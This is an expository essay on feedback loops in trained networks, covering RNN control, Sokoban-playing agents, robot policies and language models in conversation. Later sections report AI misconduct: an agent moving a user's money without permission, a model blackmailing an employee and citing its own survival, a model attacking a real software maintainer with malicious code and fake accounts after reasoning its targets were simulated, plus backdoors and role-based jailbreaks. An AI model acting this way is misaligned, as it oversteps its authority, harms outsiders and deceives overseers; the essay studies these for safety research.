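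Mathematical results can still apply to other systems. The condition $T < 1/c$ from the worked example holds for anything that obeys those two equations with $c$ between 0 and 5, whether it is a thermostat, a robot or an animal keeping its balance. To use it, a biologist would have to show that the animal corrects its errors with a single lag and that, without correction, the errors would grow at a steady rate. The biologist could then measure the lag and the growth rate to predict whether the animal can stay upright. If it stayed upright with a lag well above the limit, the equations would not describe it correctly.

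## Recurrent networks and game-playing agents trained by learning algorithms

Nearly all the agents discussed so far came from evolutionary searches. Engineers now train most neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. If the loop and the transients matter only because of some quirk of evolution, we can learn little about trained networks from evolved agents.

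A network with given weights behaves the same way however it got them, so the condition $T < 1/c$ from the worked example applies to trained networks too. But a training method could favour networks that are easier, or harder, to explain in isolation.

### One network trained with and without the loop

For *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Yoav Ger and Omri Barak trained networks of 100 neurons to bring a moving mass to rest at a target. At each step the mass obeys

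$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t$$

where $x$ is its distance from the target, $v$ is its velocity and $u$ is the network's output. The network receives $x$ but not $v$. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average of $x^2 + v^2$ over an episode of 50 steps.

In closed-loop training, the network controlled the mass. For open-loop training, Ger and Barak trained an identical network to copy a teacher network that had already learned the task. The student's inputs were random numbers that its outputs could not affect. They also tested the student by connecting it to the mass.

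The loss of the closed-loop network fell quickly, plateaued and then fell again. The student also improved at first, but then its loss on the real task rose to a sharp peak before it recovered. Over all of training, the student's error in copying the teacher fell by a factor of about ten, while its loss on the real task fell by a factor of about ten thousand.

To compare the two networks, Ger and Barak approximated each one's output as $u = -k_1x - k_2v$. The networks began and ended with similar values of $k_1$ and $k_2$ but took very different routes between them. The eigenvalues of the loop help to explain why. They show that the mass settles exactly when

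$$0 < k_1 < k_2 < 2 + \frac{k_1}{2}$$

Suppose the teacher has $k_1 = 0.10$ and $k_2 = 0.11$, and the student has 0.10 and 0.09. At a velocity of 1, their outputs differ by only 0.02, but the teacher's swings shrink by half a per cent at each step while the student's grow by half a per cent. Open-loop training penalizes the student only for the small difference in output, not for the growing swings that result.

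### Short-sighted improvement against a stable loop

Ger and Barak then analyzed closed-loop training mathematically. They made the neurons linear, fixed the input weights and assumed that the recurrent weights have the simple form $W = \mathbf{p}\mathbf{q}^\top$, which resembles what their trained networks had developed. The activity of all 100 neurons then depends on just two numbers, the current position and a memory $c$ of earlier positions. The whole loop becomes

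$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + a\,x_t + b\,c_t, \qquad c_{t+1} = d\,x_t + e\,c_t$$

(Ger and Barak use a fourth variable, which always equals the position.) Here $a$ is the direct effect of position on the output, $b$ is the effect of the memory, and $d$ and $e$ determine what enters the memory and how long it lasts. Each is an overlap between two of the network's weight vectors.

Early in training the recurrent weights hardly change, so only $a$ matters, and the eigenvalues are $1 \pm \sqrt{a}$. Training makes $a$ slightly negative, so the network always pushes the mass back towards the target. This policy is unstable for any negative $a$, because the eigenvalues have magnitude $\sqrt{1+|a|}$, which is greater than 1, and disturbances therefore grow.

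It is still a great improvement within 50 steps. A mass that starts at the target with a velocity of 1 drifts 50 units if nothing pushes it, but with $a = -0.01$ it stays within 12.7 units of the target. After 1,000 steps, however, its swings would reach about 1,450 units, further than the 1,000 it would have drifted with no control.

To stop the swings from growing, the network has to respond to velocity, which it can estimate by comparing the current position with an earlier one. For example, if $a = -0.3$, $bd = 0.2$ and $e = 0$, the output is

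$$u_t = -0.1\,x_t - 0.2\,(x_t - x_{t-1})$$

and the swings shrink by about 5 per cent at each step. Ger and Barak call this part of training "building a world model", although in the reduced system the model is a single remembered number.

The loss stays on its plateau while this memory develops, because two aims conflict. Changes that improve the first few steps of an episode tend to make the loop less stable, and changes that stabilize it tend to make the first few steps worse. Ger and Barak represented the conflict with a combined loss,

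$$L = \alpha L_{\text{long}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{short}}$$

where $L_{\text{long}}$ depends on the loop's largest eigenvalue and $L_{\text{short}}$ on the start of the episode. With $\alpha = 0$ the eigenvalue moved away from the stable region, and with $\alpha = 1$ it moved straight down towards it. Only a mixture reproduced the inward spiral seen in the trained networks.

They tested this explanation by training several networks from the same starting weights with episodes of different lengths. Short episodes pushed the loop away from stability and long ones pushed it towards stability, as the theory predicts. The plateau ended when the loop became stable, and further training removed the remaining oscillation. The training method partly caused the eigenvalue's zigzag path, since the conflict was milder with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight.

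The same pattern appeared in a harder task, in which a network moved a cursor to follow a target that moved at several frequencies. Networks in the loop learned the slow movements first, and temporarily got worse at the slowest while learning the next. People who learned a mirror-reversed version of the task also took longer to master the faster movements. However, the mathematics covers only linear networks with exact gradients, whereas reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions, often relies on rare rewards and rough estimates of the gradient.

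Both networks ended with similar gains, so we can't tell from the gains whether a network learned inside the loop. The weights themselves may differ, since two numbers are a coarse summary of 100 neurons. We can therefore predict the finished network's behaviour without knowing its training history, though we still need to know how the mass responds to its commands. With $k_1 = 0.5$ and $k_2 = 1$, the mass settles. If each command produced three times the acceleration, the effective gains would be 1.5 and 3, and the same weights would drive the mass further and further from the target.

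### Fixed points and what they leave out

Researchers usually analyze trained recurrent networks by a method that David Sussillo and Barak introduced in 2013. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, describes how it works. If $F(h, x)$ is the network's next state when its present state is $h$ and its input is $x$, a computer searches for states that make

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F(h,x) - h\|^2$$

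as small as possible. Where $q$ is zero, the network stays put, and the point is a fixed point. The eigenvalues of the network's linear approximation there show in which directions nearby states approach or leave.

With $x$ held constant, this method can find the fixed points of a frozen-input portrait even when the network is too large for the portrait to be drawn. Many researchers also accept "slow points", where $q$ is small but not zero. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) does so in analysing how networks remember a stimulus during a delay with constant input. A network may linger near a slow or unstable point and then move on, so the method does not ignore transients altogether. But like any frozen-input portrait, the result does not show whether the network reaches these points during its task.

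The best argument for the method is that networks trained on the same task often have different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, tested whether the tasks require those arrangements. They trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, and all of them reached the familiar solution. They then trained more networks with a penalty for activity that could be used to predict the first network's activity.

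One task was to remember the latest signal, up or down, on each of three channels. Ordinary networks do this with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signals. The first penalized network had no stable fixed point for any combination and stored the information in oscillating activity, with slightly less precise output. In another task, ordinary networks stored an angle as a position on a ring of resting states, whereas a penalized network stored it in activity that kept rotating. This network did better than the ordinary ones when noise was high and the delay was long, but much worse when the delay was short.

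So the uniformity of ordinary networks reflects what training finds easily, not what the task requires. Buckley and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about evolved agents by restricting which attractors the agents' networks could have. The penalized networks' outputs never affected their inputs, so they are not evidence about the loop. Qian and Pehlevan also chose tasks that ordinary networks solve with attractors, and left tasks that need transients, such as timing, for later work.

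How a network solves a timing task can depend on how long it has trained. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), a network of 100 neurons had to wait 150 milliseconds before responding, 15 times the time constant of its neurons. Early in training, it used a line of slow points. That line then became a circular transient, and the network acquired a stable cycle only after more training.

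Ságodi and Park (2025), in *Dynamical Archetype Analysis*, object to classifying networks by where they would eventually settle. A memory that obeys $dx/dt = 0$ keeps any value forever, while one that obeys $dx/dt = -0.001x$ has a single attractor at zero and eventually loses any stored value. Over a task of ten time units, though, the second memory loses only about 1 per cent of its value, so the difference in attractors hardly affects behaviour. Ságodi and Park propose comparing networks over the duration of the task and in the states they actually use. For an agent in a loop with its body and environment, finding those states requires running the agent or working out its path through the world.

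How long an input lasts can also determine whether a network needs several attractors. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), a brief cue specified which rhythm a network should produce, and one mechanism the network used was to select among coexisting attractors. A sustained cue could have kept the network in the specified rhythm without the extra attractors.

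### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The strongest evidence for studying the network itself comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push may make a level unsolvable. The networks were trained by reinforcement learning and had no built-in model of the game for trying out moves. Their memory has the same layout as the board, and they perform three rounds of computation before every move.

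In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in one such network using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes of the agent's play and tested them on 1,000 more. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before playing, the plans decoded from its activity became more accurate, although the board had not changed.

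To find out whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

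| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's own route, random pattern | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

This is good causal evidence, particularly for the third layer. There were 200 levels of each type, but they were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Some random patterns also worked much better than others, which the averages don't show.

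In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained network of the same type. They found 59 "path channels", layers of memory in which activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. When they erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced the rate by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

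They also edited channels on 10,000 moves from the agent's own games to make it choose a different action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent using a probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent using a probe. The probes did worse because they also relied on channels that correlate with the plan without affecting it. Fitzpatrick's experiments on single neurons had also shown that correlation does not imply influence.

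The network builds a plan through the weights between path channels, which spread activity one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of connection in four other networks.

Both analyses depended on observing play, but to different degrees. The labels for the probes came from what the agent went on to do in whole episodes. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels by watching them during games, but could then read the connections between them directly, and these connections apply to any board. The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but they got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by making the connections that extend paths 1.4 times stronger. Its weights therefore contained a method that can work on levels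 much larger than those it had trained on, though it needed this adjustment to do so.

These results count against any claim that a network alone can never explain an agent's choices. But Sokoban is unusually well suited to such an explanation, because the agent sees the whole board, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and every push has a predictable result. The network can therefore compute the consequences of an action before the agent takes it, whereas the circle-catching agent had to move to get a better view.

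The transient claim is much better supported here than the loop claim. The network's choice of route depends on which path connects to a target first, so it usually prefers shorter routes. In a level with two equally good routes, one gained a slight early advantage and suppressed the other within the first two steps. Taufeeque and colleagues used this competition to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A list of the states in which the network could settle would omit the competition.

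### Robots that read instructions

Robots face a world that is harder to predict. Many now run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) analysed the internal workings of several such models and checked their analyses by running the robots, mostly in simulation.

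Among other tools, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. They replaced the activity of the model π0.5 with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. A version that averaged over the steps of a planned movement captured more than 95 per cent of the variation in activity, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. The lost variation included the difference between approaching an object and handling it. A version that kept the steps separate preserved most of the behaviour, so the problem was the averaging, and it could not be seen from the share of variation captured.

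Grant and colleagues also recorded the activity of two late layers while a robot did one task, then wrote the recording into those layers while it faced another. The robot's movements followed the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of cases with π0.5, but in only 52.1 and 57.0 per cent with two other models. In 50 trials with a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded place, and the arm went to the old place every time.

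They conclude that the model's movements are tied to fixed coordinates. The replay is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because late layers are overwritten at every step, so new camera images can do little to correct the arm. A model that normally follows objects well would fail in the same way, and without the replay this arm did go to the moved object. Better evidence comes from a benchmark they cite, in which π0.5 succeeded at most 38 per cent of the time after small changes to objects' positions, even though nothing interfered with its activity.

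Other researchers bring the loop in at different points. *RoboIRS* (2026) compares successful and failed runs to find the direction in which to push a model's activity, so the robot has to act before that direction can be found. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses internal features to detect failures, and sets a feature to a chosen value during a run only to check that the robot's actions depend on it.

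*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) allows a direct comparison between open-loop and closed-loop tests. The aim was to make a robot reach for a different object from the one in its instruction by editing features of the object's name. One method described each feature by a single number and the other by several. In the open-loop test, which covered only the model's first predicted movement, the single-number method reproduced 81.9 per cent of the effect of replacing the activity completely, and the other reproduced 83.8 per cent. When the robot carried out the whole task, in 60 trials with each method, it put the new object in the basket 75.0 per cent of the time with the single-number method and 93.3 per cent with the other. These scores measure different things, but someone choosing a method from the open-loop results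 alone would have seen little difference between the two.

Editing a single feature for the target's position gave the highest open-loop score, 99.7 per cent, but nobody has yet tested that edit in closed loop. It would have to change with the robot's view and state during a task, whereas the edit to the name could stay the same because the instruction does not change when the arm moves.

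## Language models in conversations and tool-using tasks

A language model is a network that engineers train to continue text. Most people encounter language models as chatbots, but many companies also run them as agents that issue commands to software tools and receive the results. In both uses, the model's output affects its next input.

### A loop made of text

The weights stay fixed during use. At each turn the model reads its context, which consists of the instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier replies and whatever its tools have returned. From the context it calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats until the reply or command is complete. The user or tool then responds. In symbols,

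$$a_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t,\, a_t,\, o_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the context at turn $t$, $a_t$ is the model's output, $p_\theta$ gives the probabilities that the weights $\theta$ assign to possible outputs, and $o_t$ is the response. If $o_t$ depends on $a_t$, the loop is closed. In a test made up of separate questions, nothing the model writes affects the next question, so the loop through the world is open.

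Lag mattered so much in the evolved agents because a falling circle keeps falling while the network is still settling. In an ordinary conversation, the user's message stays the same until the model has finished. Language models are also much larger. Candadai and Izquierdo's evolved agent had 32 adjustable numbers, while Llama 3.3 70B, discussed below, has about 70 billion.

For an investigator, the most useful difference is where the loop stores its past. An evolved agent carries its history in the states of its neurons and the position of its body, while a language model carries it mainly in recorded text. The model also has internal activity while it runs, but anyone with the weights and a transcript can recalculate it. They can therefore go back to any point, change a sentence and let the model continue. Restarting the environment is harder because a transcript shows what a tool returned,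 but not what it would have returned to a different command. An experimenter who lets the model act differently also has to rerun the tool or imitate it.

Restoring a context restores only the probabilities, and the program may pick different words the second time. The context also keeps growing, so a conversation cannot fully return to an earlier state, just as Beer's agent could not while its object was falling. Strictly speaking, such a conversation has no attractor. Researchers who use the word usually mean that some feature of the text, such as its topic or style, settles. The word should apply only if that feature reaches the same state from different starting points and returns to it after a disturbance.

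### Side effects that grow with feedback

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that this loop can make a model's behavior worse. In one experiment, a model wrote social media posts, received feedback on which were more engaging, and rewrote them. Over several rounds, the posts became more engaging but more toxic. In another example, an agent had to pay a bill from an account that held too little money. After getting an error message, it moved money from the user's other accounts without permission.

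No weights changed in either case. Feedback in the context was enough to push the model towards its goal at the expense of things nobody had listed. Pan and colleagues concluded that tests on fixed sets of questions miss the worst of this behaviour, because it appears only after feedback. The models they used are long out of date, but the bill-paying agent overstepped its authority after meeting an obstacle, much like the far more capable agent in the 2026 incident described below.

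### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

The clearest candidates for attractors in text come from a loop with almost no memory. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each round began from the latest version alone, so

$$T_{n+1} = P(T_n)$$

where $T_n$ is the text after $n$ rounds and $P$ is the model's paraphrasing. Here the whole state can repeat. The English test used 1,000 sentences by human writers.

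Although a long sentence has an enormous number of paraphrases, each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds before. Wang and colleagues compared each version from the third onwards with the one two rounds earlier, and calculated the share of characters that would have to change to turn one into the other. Their score is one minus the average of these shares, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. The scores in English included 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A score of 0.60 means that versions two rounds apart differed by 40 per cent on average, which is a loose cycle, though the average includes the early rounds before any cycle could form.

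The task encourages this pattern because a paraphrase has to differ from the latest version, and the version before that already does. The model cannot detect that it is repeating itself, since that earlier version is no longer in the context. Wang and colleagues found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating a text into another language and back.

They also disturbed the loop by picking at random from four differently worded instructions and by alternating between four models. The two-step pattern survived both, which is good evidence that it is stable and suggests that it is not specific to one model. The evidence that different starting points lead to the same cycle is weaker, because a paraphrase keeps its meaning and so each sentence has its own cycle. One could test this by starting from ten paraphrases of one sentence and checking whether they all reach the same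 pair. The loop was also more regular than ordinary use would be, because a program generated ten candidates each round and kept the most likely one.

In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues let models communicate only with themselves or with other models. Prompts that nearly reproduce themselves tended to evolve. Any model that receives such a prompt answers with something similar to it.

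### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The best-known "attractor" in language models appeared when Anthropic connected two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and gave them little instruction except that they were free to do as they liked. According to the model's 2025 system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model, 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations soon turned to consciousness and the nature of the models' own existence. They then moved on to mutual gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most were about themes such as cosmic unity, and some consisted of little more than emoji and descriptions of silence.

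Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. These averages can mislead. A spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total.

Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The friendly, open-ended conversations all began in much the same way, so they are weak evidence of convergence. Automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, provide better evidence. About 13 per cent of those interactions reached the same state within 50 turns, including one that began with plans for a criminal network and ended in fragments of Zen. Very different starts can therefore lead to this state, although most of the test interactions did not reach it within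 50 turns.

The state also depended on the rules of the conversation. When either copy could end the exchange, they usually stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not yet turned to spirituality.

*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a blog post, suggests that the model has a slight bias towards such topics, too small to notice in one reply, which grows when the model keeps building on its own output. A simple equation makes the idea testable. Let $x_n$ measure how far the conversation leans towards a topic after $n$ turns, and let

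$$x_{n+1} = g\,x_n + b$$

where $b$ is the bias that each reply adds and $g$ is the share of the existing lean that carries over. If $b = 0.02$ and $g = 0.5$, the lean never exceeds 0.04. If $g = 0.95$, the same bias takes it to 0.12 after seven turns and 0.31 after 30, on the way to 0.4. A conversation that ends after seven turns would then show little of what a longer one shows, without any difference in the model.

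For any $g$ between 0 and 1, every conversation approaches the same final value, so the word "attractor" fits. If $g$ is above 1, the lean reinforces itself, and a conversation that began far enough on the other side would move further and further in the opposite direction. Both versions fit the friendly conversations equally well. To tell them apart, an experimenter could start conversations from many different positions, or insert a request for help with a spreadsheet at turn 25 and see whether the old themes return. Thirty turns may be too few, since with $g = 0.95$ about a fifth of any initial difference would remain.

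Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, deliberately varied how conversations started by having seven models debate 20 controversial topics, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. Conversations between copies settled into regions that depended on the model, not the topic, which is the convergence that the word "attractor" requires. However, some of the measurements first subtracted what conversations on the same topic had in common, which by design removes part of the topic's influence. Ko and Geiping also had a model rate traits such as how much a speaker comments on the conversation itself, and had the speakers' stances labelled.

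Different models influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku tended to draw its partners towards its own style, whereas GPT-4.1 nano readily shifted towards its partner's. Conversations between different models usually ended somewhere between the two models' styles, as Ko and Geiping also found. Such an endpoint is a property of the pair, like the oscillation of Froese and colleagues' two single-neuron agents, so studying one model talking to itself would not reveal it.

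Some models have no characteristic endpoint. A forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes distinctive endpoints for several leading models but none for two versions of OLMo, an open model. OLMo's conversations covered varied topics and sometimes got stuck in goodbyes. A commenter questioned whether one striking ending described in the post was an attractor, and it turned out to have appeared only once. Endpoints also change between model generations. In a later test with 200 conversations per model, summarized in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, the most common topic for Claude Opus 4 was still consciousness, at about 35 per cent, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it was performativity, at about 46 per cent. The 35 per cent figure is far below the earlier 90 to 100, perhaps because it counts only each conversation's main topic.

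### Drift in a model's persona

All these studies looked mainly at text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured what happens inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, as a conversation proceeds. Developers train such models to play a helpful assistant, but the models can play many other characters.

Lu and colleagues instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average internal activity in each. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the model's activity as the usual assistant. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how closely the model's activity during that reply resembles its activity as the usual assistant.

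They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The three models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but they drifted well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the user's latest message and less on where the model was before. A numerical summary of that message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. The word "drift" fits these measurements poorly, because it suggests that the model moves a little further at each turn from wherever it was.

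On that reading, the persona has no attractor of its own, and $g$ in the equation above is close to zero for the model alone. The model resembles a quick network that follows its input closely, and the conversation supplies the memory. A reply affects what the user writes, and the user's next message moves the model. This supports the loop claim more than the transient claim. But messages in one conversation tend to resemble each other, so a message may predict the position partly because it carries information about earlier ones. An experimenter could check this by placing the same message at the end of many different conversations, which is easy to do with recorded transcripts.

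In another experiment, the model first answered a harmless question while playing a role and then received a harmful request. Replies further from the assistant end of the axis were followed by more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since the "demon" gave more harmful answers than the "angel" although both lie about equally far from the assistant.

Lu and colleagues tested the causal role of this direction by limiting how far activity could move along it. If $h$ is the activity in a layer, $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is the chosen limit, they replaced $h$ with

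$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position along the axis. If $v$ has length 1, the position is 2 and the limit is 5, the formula adds $3v$ and moves the position to exactly 5. A position above 5 stays where it is. With limits in several layers of Qwen and Llama, harmful answers to prompts that used a role to get round the models' training fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and the limit mitigated this. An intervention inside the network can therefore reduce the effect of a harmful context, though Lu and colleagues needed conversations to find out which contexts cause the drift.

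### Why one transcript is not enough

Even a single long answer contains a loop, because each sentence becomes part of the context for the next. Many recent models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of thought cannot show why the model did what it did, since the same prompt could have produced many others.

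They cut a model's reasoning at a given sentence, let the model continue from there many times and compared the outcomes. They applied this method to a fictional scenario in which a model acting as an agent sometimes blackmails an employee. For each of four models, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

A deleted idea often reappears a few lines later in a model's reasoning, which hides the effect of the deletion. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea was absent from the rest of the reasoning. They measured a sentence's importance by how much removing it changed the probabilities of the outcomes, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes.

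Some chains of thought stated that the model's survival came first, which looks like a motive. These statements were the easiest to remove, needing about one to four attempts, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, an importance of 0.002 would correspond to a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. These results are strong evidence that the stated motive did little to cause the blackmail. They don't rule out some tendency towards self-preservation in the weights, because the prompt could have produced both the statement and the plan.

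Macar and colleagues also added sentences, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the model went on to blackmail. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. The model has no separate record of who wrote a sentence, so the difference must lie in the wording and how well it fits the text before it.

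The immediate effects were much closer. In the blackmail scenario, 64.7 per cent of handwritten sentences and 67.4 per cent of resampled ones changed the plan in the text that immediately followed. A handwritten sentence may therefore change the reasoning briefly before the model returns to its earlier plan. An experimenter who inserts one and sees no change in the outcome could wrongly conclude that the idea it expresses does not matter.

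The same method can reveal influences that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a professor favoured it. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The copied text carried the hint's influence after the hint was removed, much as the position of the agent between two lamps preserved the effect of the flash.

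### Replaying an incident with Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking misuse were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to someone's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

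In its reasoning, the model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. An obvious explanation is that it attacked because it thought they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by going back to the moment before the attack and changing the context.

A long task can produce more text than a model can process at once, so a summary periodically replaces the earlier context. Järviniemi and colleagues edited that summary to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the tools' replies, so nothing reached the internet. These replies depended on what the model did, which kept the loop closed, unlike the replays of recorded input to evolved agents.

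The edits did not lower the attack rate, and even with 16 in place, the model continued the attack in every sample. In separate branches from the same summaries, Järviniemi and colleagues asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. After about four edits, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. When they added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

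Context therefore greatly affected the model's behaviour, but different facts changed its answers and its actions. Handwritten edits can understate an idea's influence, as in the blackmail experiments, and these edits appeared beside a summary of work already heading towards the attack. This can't fully explain the difference, because the same edits did change the answers.

The case recalls Clark's objection to Beer, that a creature can judge correctly and still act wrongly. But the model's two outputs came from different contexts, because a direct question adds text that draws attention to the harm. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people, but only three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real. A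 comment on the forum post *Mapping LLM attractor states* raises a similar problem with asking models to report their own state, since the result may reflect the question as much as the conversation before it.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported a conclusion that would let the task continue. As the task went on, the model also said more often that the maintainer was simulated, without new evidence. Its earlier text may have influenced what it wrote later, as the hinted reasoning did in Macar and colleagues' experiment. Separating this influence from the effect of a long task would require resampling from several points with the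 earlier claims removed.

To test whether the incident was a fluke, they built 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while six other models did so in 8 per cent or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the tools' replies were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models made far fewer such attempts than Mythos 5, but they also more often identified the scenario as a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models' lower rates could reflect better conduct, better detection of tests or both.

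When they stopped short of an attack, most of the newer models mainly wrote that it would be harmful or out of bounds, while Mythos 5 mainly wrote about practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an email account. The same weights might well have attacked more often if accounts had been easier to open.

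## Whether interpreting a trained model requires its deployment context

Interpretability research explains a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings. The deployment context, which consists of the instructions, users, tools, memory and surroundings present when the model is used, also affects that behaviour. Whether researchers need to study this context depends on what they want to know.

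### Three questions about the same weights

A model's weights determine what it would do in any given context, apart from the random choice of words. Anyone who has the weights can supply a context and calculate the probability of every reply. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gives this as a reason to study weights, because behavioural tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. Gemma 3, a family of small open models, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about $10^{54}$ different ten-token prompts.

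A network's weights can fully determine a behaviour that no one could find by inspecting them in any reasonable time. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a result by Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Someone who constructs the weights of certain simple networks can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure can detect, provided that some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

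Which contexts will arise? With contexts $c_t$, outputs $a_t$ and responses $o_t$ as before, the probability of a whole run of $n$ turns is

$$P(\text{run}) = p(c_0)\prod_{t=0}^{n-1} p_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\; q(o_t \mid c_t, a_t)$$

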